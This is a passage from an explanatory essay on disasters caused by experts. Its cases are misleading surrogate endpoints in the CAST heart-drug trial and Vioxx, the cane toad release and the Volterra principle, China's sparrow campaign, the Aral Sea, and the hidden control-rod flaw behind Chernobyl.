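To show that a heart drug saves lives, researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, a quicker result they expect to track the outcome patients care about. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumor size instead of survival. This proxy can mislead in the same way as a reading from Midgley's test engine.

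Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients die about four times as often as other survivors, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Cardiologists also knew that an extra beat could kill by setting off a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. In the 1980s two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats better than older drugs did, and patients tolerated them well. The FDA approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors began prescribing them for milder ones. Company records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of serious trouble, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). But no trial had shown that patients whose extra beats went away lived longer.

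The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded that trial, CAST, which began enrolling in June 1987. The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs, which now included a third, moricizine. The main comparison included only patients in whom a drug had succeeded by the surrogate measure, reducing extra beats by at least 80 percent. The investigators randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo.

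The investigators were confident enough to plan a statistical test for benefit only. Before the first patient joined, the trial's independent monitoring board added a guideline for detecting harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

They needed it within two years. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
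|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm, including cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The board stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Testing of moricizine continued in a redesigned trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients on the drug died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

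The board had seen a warning seven months earlier, when 19 sudden deaths had been reported in one group and 3 in the other. It did not know which group was taking the drugs and decided that it was too early to act. That decision was more defensible than it now looks, because late reports from the clinics changed the counts to 22 and 10, and early trends can reverse. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes such a reversal with the heart drug atenolol. Patients taking it died more often at first, by a margin that would usually count as statistically significant, but the finished trial of 16,000 people found that it cut deaths by 15 percent.

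The most likely explanation for the CAST result is that extra beats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them doesn't repair the damage, and the drugs themselves can provoke lethal rhythms. A surrogate is reliable only if the drug affects survival entirely through what is being measured, so it isn't enough that patients with worse readings die more often.

Cardiologists had some evidence of such a route. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey, found that 98 percent of respondents had seen these kinds of drugs make a patient's rhythm worse. Even Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, wanted to treat only a minority of patients. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) repeats, without testing it, the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the doubters lost.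 According to Holman, drug companies backed the organizer of a conference where experts accepted the suppression of extra beats as grounds for approval, and the organizer steered the discussion away from objections. If the account is right, the experts' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked to an ordinary doctor.

A small trial of a related drug, lorcainide, might have given a much clearer warning. Nine of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that the investigators still concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular rhythms, and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. The final heart recordings could include only surviving patients. The team ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, after the manufacturer had dropped the drug for commercial reasons, so doctors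 who were prescribing similar drugs got no warning from it.

More than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when CAST stopped, according to the manufacturers' estimate in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Many had never had a heart attack, so the trial's death rate doesn't apply to every user, but if it applied to a tenth of them, the drugs killed roughly 900 people in ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that some doctors have since overcorrected by withholding flecainide from people with other heart conditions, whom CAST did not study.

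Other trials had results like CAST's. DeMets and colleagues describe milrinone, which improved heart function and the ability to exercise in patients with heart failure but raised their death rate from 24 to 30 percent. They chose their examples because the trials went badly, so the list does not show how often surrogates fail.

### The rule of three

No one saw the danger in the records of those 3,000 patients. People can easily overestimate how strongly the absence of a reported harm in that many patients suggests that a drug is safe, even when doctors would recognize the harm at once.

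Suppose a drug harms a fraction *p* of its users. The chance that *n* patients in a trial all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. If the researchers see no cases, they can reasonably rule out any value of *p* that would have made such luck less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

- e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05
- *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require the use of the *rule of three* for harms that did not appear in trials. Under this rule, if there are no cases among 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, that rate would mean 10,000 cases. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't show whether it is. To lower the limit to 100 cases, a company would need 300,000 patients without a case.

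Only people who could suffer the harm, and who stay in the trial long enough for it to appear, count toward *n*. For thalidomide and birth defects, *n* was effectively zero, so the rule sets no upper limit on the risk.

Harm is even harder to detect when it is a common disease, because researchers will see cases whether or not the drug causes any. Suppose 8 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises the rate by a third. A trial needs about 20,000 people on the drug and 20,000 on placebo to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in a year. Among a million users, the same increase causes about 2,700 extra heart attacks a year.

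### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause bleeding ulcers because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other. To show the benefit, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with the older drug naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems. Patients taking Vioxx also had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, 20 versus 4 in the full count.

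VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The investigators favored naproxen, which makes blood clot less easily, much as aspirin does. But for naproxen alone to explain a fivefold difference, it would have to prevent four out of five heart attacks, and aspirin prevents perhaps a third at best. There were so few cases that chance could have exaggerated the difference, so in 2000 it was still conceivable that chance and a modest benefit from naproxen together explained the result. That possibility was a weak reason for reassurance about a drug that millions of people were taking. *Long-term use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and the risk of myocardial infarction* followed an earlier study in which the same team found that naproxen had little or no protective effect.

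Other researchers published concerns in 2001, and a 2002 analysis that included unpublished FDA data found a significant increase in serious clotting events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Merck, which had billions of dollars in annual sales at stake, kept Vioxx on the market until September 2004.

Merck stopped selling Vioxx because of APPROVe, a trial it had started in the hope that the drug would also prevent colon polyps. The trial had a placebo group and used half the dose given in VIGOR. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. Merck at first said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have explained why shorter trials missed it. The investigators later had to retract that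 statement because their statistics did not support it. Too few events occurred in the early months to show whether there was a difference.

Estimates of the total harm depend heavily on the assumptions. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, first calculated that Vioxx had caused about 28,000 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States than the rival drug Celebrex would have. In 2005 he and his colleagues raised the estimate to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. They multiplied the increase in risk seen in trials by the number of prescriptions and by the rate of heart disease among similar patients. The rate of heart disease varied by more than half between the studies they used, which accounts for most of the range. Merck disputed the figures, and the trial data behind them rest on a few dozen events. But unless almost everyone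 affected survived, even the earlier, lower estimate implies far more than the few hundred deaths needed to count Vioxx as an expert-made catastrophe.

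## Interventions in ecosystems: cane toads, sparrows and the Aral Sea

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients stopped taking it, but an animal released into a new country is harder to remove because it breeds and spreads on its own.

One species can also affect another through a third, which ecologists call an *indirect effect*. For example, a farmer who kills a bird for eating grain spares the insects the bird would have eaten, and those insects may eat more grain than the bird did. Indirect effects are easy to miss because often nobody was thinking about the third species. Field tests can reveal some of them, but the specialists and governments behind several of the worst interventions ran none.

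### Cane toads in Queensland

Sugar growers in Queensland had been losing cane since the 1880s to native beetles, whose grubs eat the roots. Entomologists at the state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations spent about 25 years on the problem. They worked out the life cycles of several of the beetles and tested insecticides, soil fumigation, fungi and native insects, but found nothing both cheap and effective.

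In 1932 the researcher Raquel Dexter told a congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico that the toads which planters had imported to the island ate beetles. Grubs had also become scarcer there. Dexter's dissections showed what the toads ate, but not that they had reduced the grubs. According to the blogger jpbenney (2017), Nigel Turvey's history of the toads attributes the decline to unusually wet seasons that waterlogged the soil.

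Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the Queensland bureau, collected 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935 and bred them near Gordonvale. On 19 August he and his colleagues released 2,400. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* quotes the historian Peter Griggs, who found no evidence that they had first checked whether the toads would eat the local beetles, which were different species from those in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. No one assessed the risk to other animals either. The bureau had tested its earlier remedies carefully, so the omission wasn't for lack of skill.

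Part of the explanation may be that almost everyone agreed. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* lists support from a published paper, international reviewers, Australia's main scientific body, the sugar industry, the state premier and the prime minister. Much of this support seems to have relied on the same reports from other sugar islands, which would make it weaker evidence than the number of supporters suggests.

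Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was the only opponent to speak publicly. He warned that the toad, which eats almost anything and has few enemies, might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Other scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias. He persuaded the federal health authorities to ban further releases in December 1935, but the bureau and the growers lobbied the premier, who lobbied the prime minister, and the ban ended in September 1936.

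### What the toads did

The entomologists hoped that the toads would catch the beetles on the ground, where the beetles land to lay their eggs. Cane Toads in Oz's *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*, from biologist Richard Shine's research team, rejects the popular story that the entomologists forgot that beetles fly and toads don't.

The toads presumably caught some beetles, but growers gained little or nothing. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the releases. Harvests vary with the weather, so a small benefit could have escaped notice, but the growers had hoped for a large one. *A famous failure* suggests that indirect effects canceled out any benefit from the toads. Toads eat ants and poison monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. They are also safe food for native rodents, which eat sugarcane too.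 Nobody measured these effects in the 1930s, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The evidence about native predators is better. Australia has no native toads, and many of its animals have no defense against toad poison. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of monitor lizard at 45 sites, some occupied by toads for decades and others not yet reached. Populations of yellow-spotted monitors, which live in the tropical north, had collapsed at most of the sites with toads and showed few signs of recovery after up to 80 years. Earlier studies had recorded declines of more than 90 percent when toads arrived. Lace monitors, on the east coast, were largely unaffected.

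Comparing sites like this can mislead because the sites also differ in ways unrelated to toads. Small mammals, which monitor lizards also eat, had nearly vanished from the tropical sites, so the monitors there may have had little to hunt except toads. But when researchers taught wild yellow-spotted monitors to avoid toads, they survived the invasion better than untrained ones, which is strong evidence that toads were killing monitors.

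Other effects were milder than one might expect. According to Shine's team, several studies found no decline in frogs, even though toads compete with them and sometimes eat them. This is apparently because toads kill so many of the snakes and lizards that eat frogs. As far as the team knows, toads have not driven any native species extinct, and many predators become more common again over the decades. It is unknown whether they have returned to their old numbers, because nobody counted them before the toads arrived. The first survey of the damage appeared in 1975, forty years after the release.

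### Prickly pear and the value of a test

Froggatt's warning also compared the toad to a cactus. Prickly pear, which settlers had brought from the Americas, had overrun an area of Queensland and New South Wales about the size of the United Kingdom by the 1920s. A government board sent entomologists abroad to collect insects that fed on it. The most promising was an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*. The entomologists put its caterpillars on crops and other useful plants, and found that the caterpillars starved rather than eat them. They released the moth in 1926, and within about seven years it had destroyed most of the cactus. This success made the toads seem more likely to work, although nobody had tested them in the same way and a toad's diet is far broader.

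The original tests were sound, but only for Australia, where the moth was safe partly because there are no native cacti. In 1957 people released it in the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native prickly pears.

A few weeks of similar tests on the toad would have shown whether it ate the cane beetles and what happened to a lizard that ate a toad. They probably would not have revealed the effect on rats. A trial in an open cane field might have, but because toads breed, that trial would itself have released them into the wild.

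Testing is worth more when a mistake is permanent. Suppose that a release has a 95 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 5 percent chance of doing harm, and that a test costing 1 would settle which. If the harm is permanent and costs 100, the average values are:

- release at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- test first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

If people could instead undo the harm after losing only 10, releasing at once would be worth 9, more than testing first. Releasing at once is better than doing nothing in both cases, so a planner who never considers a test would choose it each time.

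The cane toad invasion has proved close to permanent. The toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometers, and Downie (2023) puts their number at about 200 million, so the volunteers who catch them make little difference. By contrast, blood lead in Shanghai fell sharply within a year of the start of the phase-out of leaded gasoline. Extinction is even more permanent than the toad invasion. The review *The impacts of biological invasions* (2025) cites the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that officials released on Pacific islands to eat another introduced snail, and which has caused native species there to decline or disappear.

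### The Volterra principle

If Shine and his colleagues are right, the toads helped the beetles by killing the beetles' predators. A farmer can likewise end up helping a pest by using an insecticide that kills its predators, even if the insecticide kills the pest just as readily.

The explanation began with fish. During the First World War, when fishing in the Adriatic declined, the proportion of predators in the catch rose, and after the war it fell again. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model, which Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, sets out as two equations:

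- dx/dt = rx − axy
- dy/dt = bxy − my

Here *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. The prey grow at rate *r* without predators, and the predators die off at rate *m* without prey. The constants *a* and *b* determine how much the prey lose and the predators gain when the two meet.

In this model both populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Dividing the second equation by *y* gives the predators' growth rate, *bx* − *m*. Over a full cycle the number of predators returns to its starting value, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of prey is therefore *m*/*b*. By the same reasoning, the average number of predators is *r*/*a*.

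Now suppose that a farmer sprays continuously and kills both species at the rate *d*. The prey's growth rate falls to *r* − *d*, and the predators' death rate rises to *m* + *d*, so the averages become:

- prey: (*m* + *d*)/*b*
- predators: (*r* − *d*)/*a*

The average number of prey goes up, a result called the *Volterra principle*. Each predator has to eat more to make up for the extra deaths, so the predator population can hold steady only when prey are more plentiful. The principle holds as long as *d* is smaller than *r*, because a stronger spray would wipe out both species.

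For example, if the monthly rates are *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.2, with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.0002, there are on average 1,000 pests and 50 predators without spraying. A spray that kills both at a rate of 0.1 a month raises the average number of pests to 1,500 and lowers the average number of predators to 40.

If both populations start at their old averages, the spray reduces the pests to about 900 in the first two months. They pass 1,000 again after about four months and later peak at around 2,300. A grower who ran a three-month trial would conclude that the spray worked, and might respond to the later outbreak by spraying more.

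In the formula, the average number of pests depends on the predators' death rate but not on how fast the spray kills pests. So even a spray that killed pests much faster than predators would raise the average number of pests, as long as it did not kill pests faster than they could breed.

Räz notes that many mathematical biologists consider Volterra's model unrealistic, because small changes to the equations can alter how the populations behave. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) found that the principle also holds in several other kinds of model, including simulations of individual animals. The principle is therefore less likely to be a quirk of Volterra's equations, though different models can share a false assumption, such as that the predator eats only one kind of prey.

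The experience of citrus growers in California fits the principle. By the 1880s, the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was devastating their groves. In 1888 and 1889 they imported one of its predators, the vedalia beetle, which soon brought the scale under control. The pest made a dramatic comeback in 1946. The online textbook Biology Pages dates the first use of the insecticide DDT in the groves to that year. DDT also killed the beetles. *Lotka-Volterra Models* (Mahaffy, 2004) uses the outbreak to illustrate Volterra's equations more than it tests them, since it gives no measured death rates. The growers could at least reverse this mistake by changing how they sprayed.

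### China's campaign against sparrows

The Chinese government deliberately set out to eliminate a predator, the sparrow. Farmers had told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, so he put them on a list of four pests, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Sparrows do eat grain, but they feed their young mostly on insects. The biologist Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences objected, pointing out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744 and had to import more birds after outbreaks of insects. Zhu asked for research into the harms and benefits before the government acted.

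China's campaign to exterminate sparrows began in 1958. Millions of people destroyed nests, shot at birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed roughly two billion sparrows in two years. By late 1959 insects were spreading, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report with detailed data on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of four pests to be eliminated.

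By then China was in the middle of a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Historians had long suspected that the loss of the sparrows made it worse. In *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025), Frank, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much. No one had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used climate, soil and modern sightings to estimate how well each county suited the birds. They compared harvests in 610 rural counties before and after the campaign began.

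Before 1958, a county's suitability for sparrows did not predict its harvests. Afterward, each increase of one standard deviation in suitability was associated with a further drop of 5.3 percent in rice and 8.7 percent in wheat. "Campaigning for Extinction" estimates that the killing of sparrows accounts for about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine.

The annual death rate also rose more in the counties better suited to sparrows, from 12.3 per 1,000 people in 1954–57 to 21.2 in 1958–61, compared with a rise from 11.8 to 17.9 in the less suited counties. Frank and colleagues attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign, or between 4 and 12 percent of the famine's total. One cause was that the state demanded more grain from the counties with the most sparrows, apparently because officials expected better harvests there.

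The main difficulty is that the campaign coincided with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's program of forced collective farming and industry, which could have hurt some counties more than others. The team controlled for many of its effects, including steel production and grain quotas, and the results held up. They also found that sweet potatoes, which grow underground where many pests can't reach them, did better in areas suited to sparrows. That fits their account, but the state did not requisition sweet potatoes, so farmers facing higher quotas had another reason to plant them. There are also no systematic records of where insects damaged crops. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the campaign made the famine worse, but the figure of two million is much less certain.

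The sparrow campaign is a poor example of expertise failing, because the biologists were right. The failure was in communication, since their warning reached Mao but did not convince him. The government also didn't need to kill sparrows everywhere at once. It could have cleared them from a few counties for two summers and compared the harvests. After 1978, partly because of disasters like this one, China's leaders came to favor testing policies on a small scale first.

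### The Aral Sea

Soviet planners foresaw the most visible damage to the Aral Sea, a salt lake in Central Asia that was the fourth-largest lake in the world in 1960. The lake has no outlet, so it shrinks when its two rivers bring in less water than evaporates. The government wanted the river water to irrigate crops, mainly cotton, and in 1954 it began digging the Kara Kum Canal, which eventually carried water 1,300 kilometers into the desert.

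Gradually expanding irrigation seemed safe at first. Between 1900 and 1960 the irrigated area grew from about three million hectares to five million, with no measurable effect on the flow into the sea. According to the geographer Philip Micklin, in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), this was because the rivers lost less water to floodplains and marshes as farmers took more. By the 1960s those savings had run out, and further withdrawals reduced the flow into the sea.

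The planners did not rely on the earlier record, however. Micklin reports that in the 1950s and 1960s they predicted that the new irrigation would shrink the sea substantially. A number of experts accepted this loss as worthwhile because river water brought in far more money per cubic meter when used for irrigation than when it flowed into the sea. Some favored letting the Aral shrink to a pool of brine.

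The planners counted the Aral Sea's tangible economic benefits, such as fish, but left out most of its other effects. Experts claimed that the sea hardly affected the climate beyond its shores. They expected the dry seabed to form a hard crust of salt that would keep the more poisonous salts from blowing away, and some even hoped to farm the seabed. A few scientists warned of serious side effects, but the planners ignored them.

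The crust never formed, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year off the seabed, some of it onto farmland hundreds of kilometers away. Summers grew hotter and winters colder. In the northern delta of the Amu Darya, one of the two rivers, the growing season shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations had to switch to rice. The fishery had landed 48,000 tonnes in 1957 and supported some 60,000 jobs. By the early 1980s the commercial catch was zero, and 20 of the 24 native fish species had disappeared.

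Official forecasts also underestimated how much the sea would shrink. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes a 1975 commission that predicted a water level of 46.3 meters by 1990, about 7 meters below the 1960 level. The actual level was 38 meters, a fall more than twice as large. The commission had assumed improvements in irrigation that never happened.

The sea split into northern and southern parts in the late 1980s. *Reclaiming the Aral Sea*, by Micklin and Aladin, reports that the southern part shrank from 708 cubic kilometers of water before the split to 75 by 2007. By then it was about three times as salty as the ocean. Its eastern basin dried out completely in 2014, and most of the old southern seabed is now desert. Uzbekistan still depends on the river that once fed the southern part, so a full recovery would mean giving up a great deal of farmland.

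The northern part of the Aral Sea was small enough to save. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam across the channel between the two parts, which keeps the water of the other river, the Syr Darya, in the north. By 2011 the water there was nearly as fresh as before 1960, according to EBSCO, and native fish had returned. The dam also reduces the amount of water that reaches the south.

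## Safety knowledge that never reached the operators: Chernobyl

Mao and the Soviet water planners dismissed scientists' warnings, but the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, were never warned that the emergency shutdown button could make the reactor's power rise. The reactor's designers had known this for more than two years when the operators pressed the button on 26 April 1986.

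The reactor was an RBMK, a large Soviet type. Nikolaus Muellner recounts that it came third in a feasibility study for the site, but that officials chose it because the parts were available. One ministry was responsible for the design and another for running the plant.

### How the reactor became unstable

A reactor runs steadily when each splitting of a uranium nucleus causes one more on average. *Reactivity* measures how far the chain reaction is above or below that balance. Most neutrons emerge at once, but about half a percent emerge up to a minute or so later, which keeps changes in power slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds that half percent, the chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can double in a fraction of a second.

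In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more uranium, and water in about 1,660 tubes carries away the heat. The water also absorbs neutrons, but steam absorbs far fewer, so more steam means more reactivity, more power and then more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor in which steam raises reactivity has a *positive void coefficient*. In most Western reactors, water both carries away the heat and slows the neutrons, so losing water slows the reaction.

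The RBMK's reactivity rose by 0.0002 to 0.00025 for each percent of the coolant's volume that turned to steam, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If all the coolant turned to steam, reactivity would rise by 0.02 to 0.025, four to five times the 0.005 that separates a controllable reactor from an uncontrollable one.

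The operators were preparing to test a safety feature. If the plant lost outside power, the pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators started, and the designers had proposed drawing it from a turbine as it spun down. In a 1982 test, the turbine had failed to supply suitable current for long enough, so the plant had modified the equipment and was repeating the test.

The test required lower power, which caused *xenon poisoning*. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon as fast as it forms. When power drops, the existing iodine keeps decaying into xenon, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, so the xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction.

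The operators began reducing power early on 25 April. They held the reactor at about half power for much of the day, partly because the grid controller in Kiev needed the electricity, and resumed the reduction that night. The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. At 00:28, as an operator switched between automatic control systems, power collapsed to 30 megawatts or less. Xenon in the reactor was absorbing neutrons, so the operators compensated by pulling out more of the control rods, which also absorb them. This raised power to only 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that level.

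No rule set a minimum power for the reactor, and the designers had not analyzed how it behaved below half power. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA printed with INSAG's, concluded that the reactor was most dangerous at low power, though low power may have looked like the cautious choice. The commission also blamed incentives that favored production and a habit of meeting set goals at all costs.

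The plant's rules measured the control rods remaining in the core by the *operating reactivity margin*, the equivalent number of fully inserted rods. The margin was normally at least 26 rods, and below 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once. Just before the test it was about 8. The operators probably did not know this, because the control room had no display for the margin, and the computer that calculated it was some 50 meters away and took 10 to 15 minutes. With so few rods in the core, the water absorbed a larger share of the neutrons, so boiling it away would raise reactivity even more.

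### Why the shutdown button raised power

Each main control rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, which kept water out of the space the absorber left when the rod was raised. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the absorber entered the top of the core and reduced reactivity there, while the graphite pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the bottom and increased reactivity there. The rod moved at 0.4 meters per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water, and the whole rod took 18 seconds to go in.

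In ordinary operation the rods already partway into the core would have outweighed this effect. Calculations made after the accident show how much depended on the margin:

| Margin when someone pressed the button | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong reduction |
| About 15 rods | A weak reduction over the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | An increase for the first eight seconds |

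Xenon buildup in the middle of the core made matters worse because it caused the top and bottom to behave almost like separate reactors. Absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight pumps slowed along with the turbine, but for about half a minute the recorded readings were not alarming. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button; the commission could not establish why. Alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later. The surge boiled more water, which raised power further, and the fuel burst. The designers had protected the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover against the failure of only two tubes at once. Steam from the broken tubes lifted the cover, and the control rods jammed about halfway in.

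INSAG thinks the rods were probably decisive. Three Soviet computer models all showed power rising after someone pressed the button, but their peaks were 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes a rival view, that the surge was set off by water boiling at the bottom of the core as the pumps slowed. Readings were steady before the button was pressed, which is evidence against this view but doesn't rule it out. INSAG adds that the exact trigger hardly matters, since either weakness could have destroyed the reactor.

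### Warnings before 1986

The designers had calculated that if the reactor lost all its water, reactivity would rise at first and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. From 1973 onward, measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, cast doubt on this by showing that the void coefficient became strongly positive as the fuel aged. By 1980, new calculations showed that losing the water would make the power rise uncontrollably.

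On 30 November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel tube and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a commission of the ministry that had designed the reactor understood that the design was at fault. By May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the science behind the RBMK, was calling for an additional, faster shutdown system, which no RBMK had until after Chernobyl.

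Operators at the other plants did not learn the real causes of the Leningrad accident. They received a new rule, the 15-rod limit, without the full reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff understood the limit as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. Nothing in their documents said that, at a low margin, the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

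The clearest warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that the control rods could add reactivity as they entered the core. Tests on the new Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded, showed the same effect. In December the Kurchatov Institute described it as extremely dangerous and wrote that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

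In February 1984 the chief designer's institute told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 out of 211. It never imposed the limit, and nobody changed the operating rules. The limit would have given little protection anyway, because by the commission's estimate it still allowed a margin of three to five rods.

The designers' letter did reach the plant, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the operators were ignorant. *Prelude*, an anonymous blog post, claims that the letter gave little detail, was written to sound reassuring, and went no further than the plant's managers. That would explain much of the operators' ignorance, but a blog post is weak evidence.

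The evidence that the industry was secretive in general is better. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before 1986, which officials hid even from the industry's own managers and operators. The operators also could not rely on an independent regulator to tell them, because until 1984 the nuclear safety committee belonged to the ministry that designed the reactors.

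### The verdicts of 1986 and 1992

In August 1986 Soviet experts presented their account of the accident in Vienna, and INSAG relied on it for the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, the experts admitted to the positive void coefficient. But they said nothing about the control rods, and blamed the accident mainly on an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff.

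On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the accident on the control rods and the void coefficient. He later wrote to the country's leaders as well. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that reduced the causes to staff errors. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect abroad in 1987, after foreign analysts had struggled to reproduce the power surge without taking it into account.

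INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, appeared in 1992 and corrected several of the charges:

| INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed |
| An operator's error caused the collapse in power | The cause is unknown |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorize it, and did; it did not affect the accident |
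| An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The operators ran the reactor with too small a margin | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realized |

The first verdict had therefore judged the operators partly in hindsight, by rules written only after the accident. INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and to a poor *safety culture*, meaning that the organizations involved did not give safety the priority it needed. It found this fault among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

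### The remaining case against the operators

INSAG still criticized the operators, calling some of their critical actions "most ill judged." They had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for hours on 25 April, and did so again before the test. They left the emergency cooling disconnected for about 11 hours at half power, which did no harm but suggests a casual attitude. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. INSAG also argues that they had raised so many control rods so far that even well-designed rods could not have shut the reactor down quickly. This is the strongest of the criticisms because it does not depend on a flaw that nobody had told the operators about.

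The Soviet commission was more lenient, pointing out that the reactor could have reached a similar state without any misconduct. If an automatic system had cut power from its normal level, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods within about an hour. The rules would then have required a shutdown, which could have caused the same accident. The commission also believed, subject to further study, that using the emergency shutdown at any point from about 00:30 on the night of the test would have damaged the core. If so, an operator who noticed the low margin and obeyed the rule would have damaged the core by pressing the same button an hour earlier. The operators probably should have given up the test when power collapsed, before they pulled out more rods.

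Dyatlov received a ten-year prison sentence and served about three years. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) rejects the second report too. In particular, he denies that the heavy flow of water destabilized the reactor by making the coolant start boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the commission confirms his main complaint, that nobody had warned the staff about the shutdown system.

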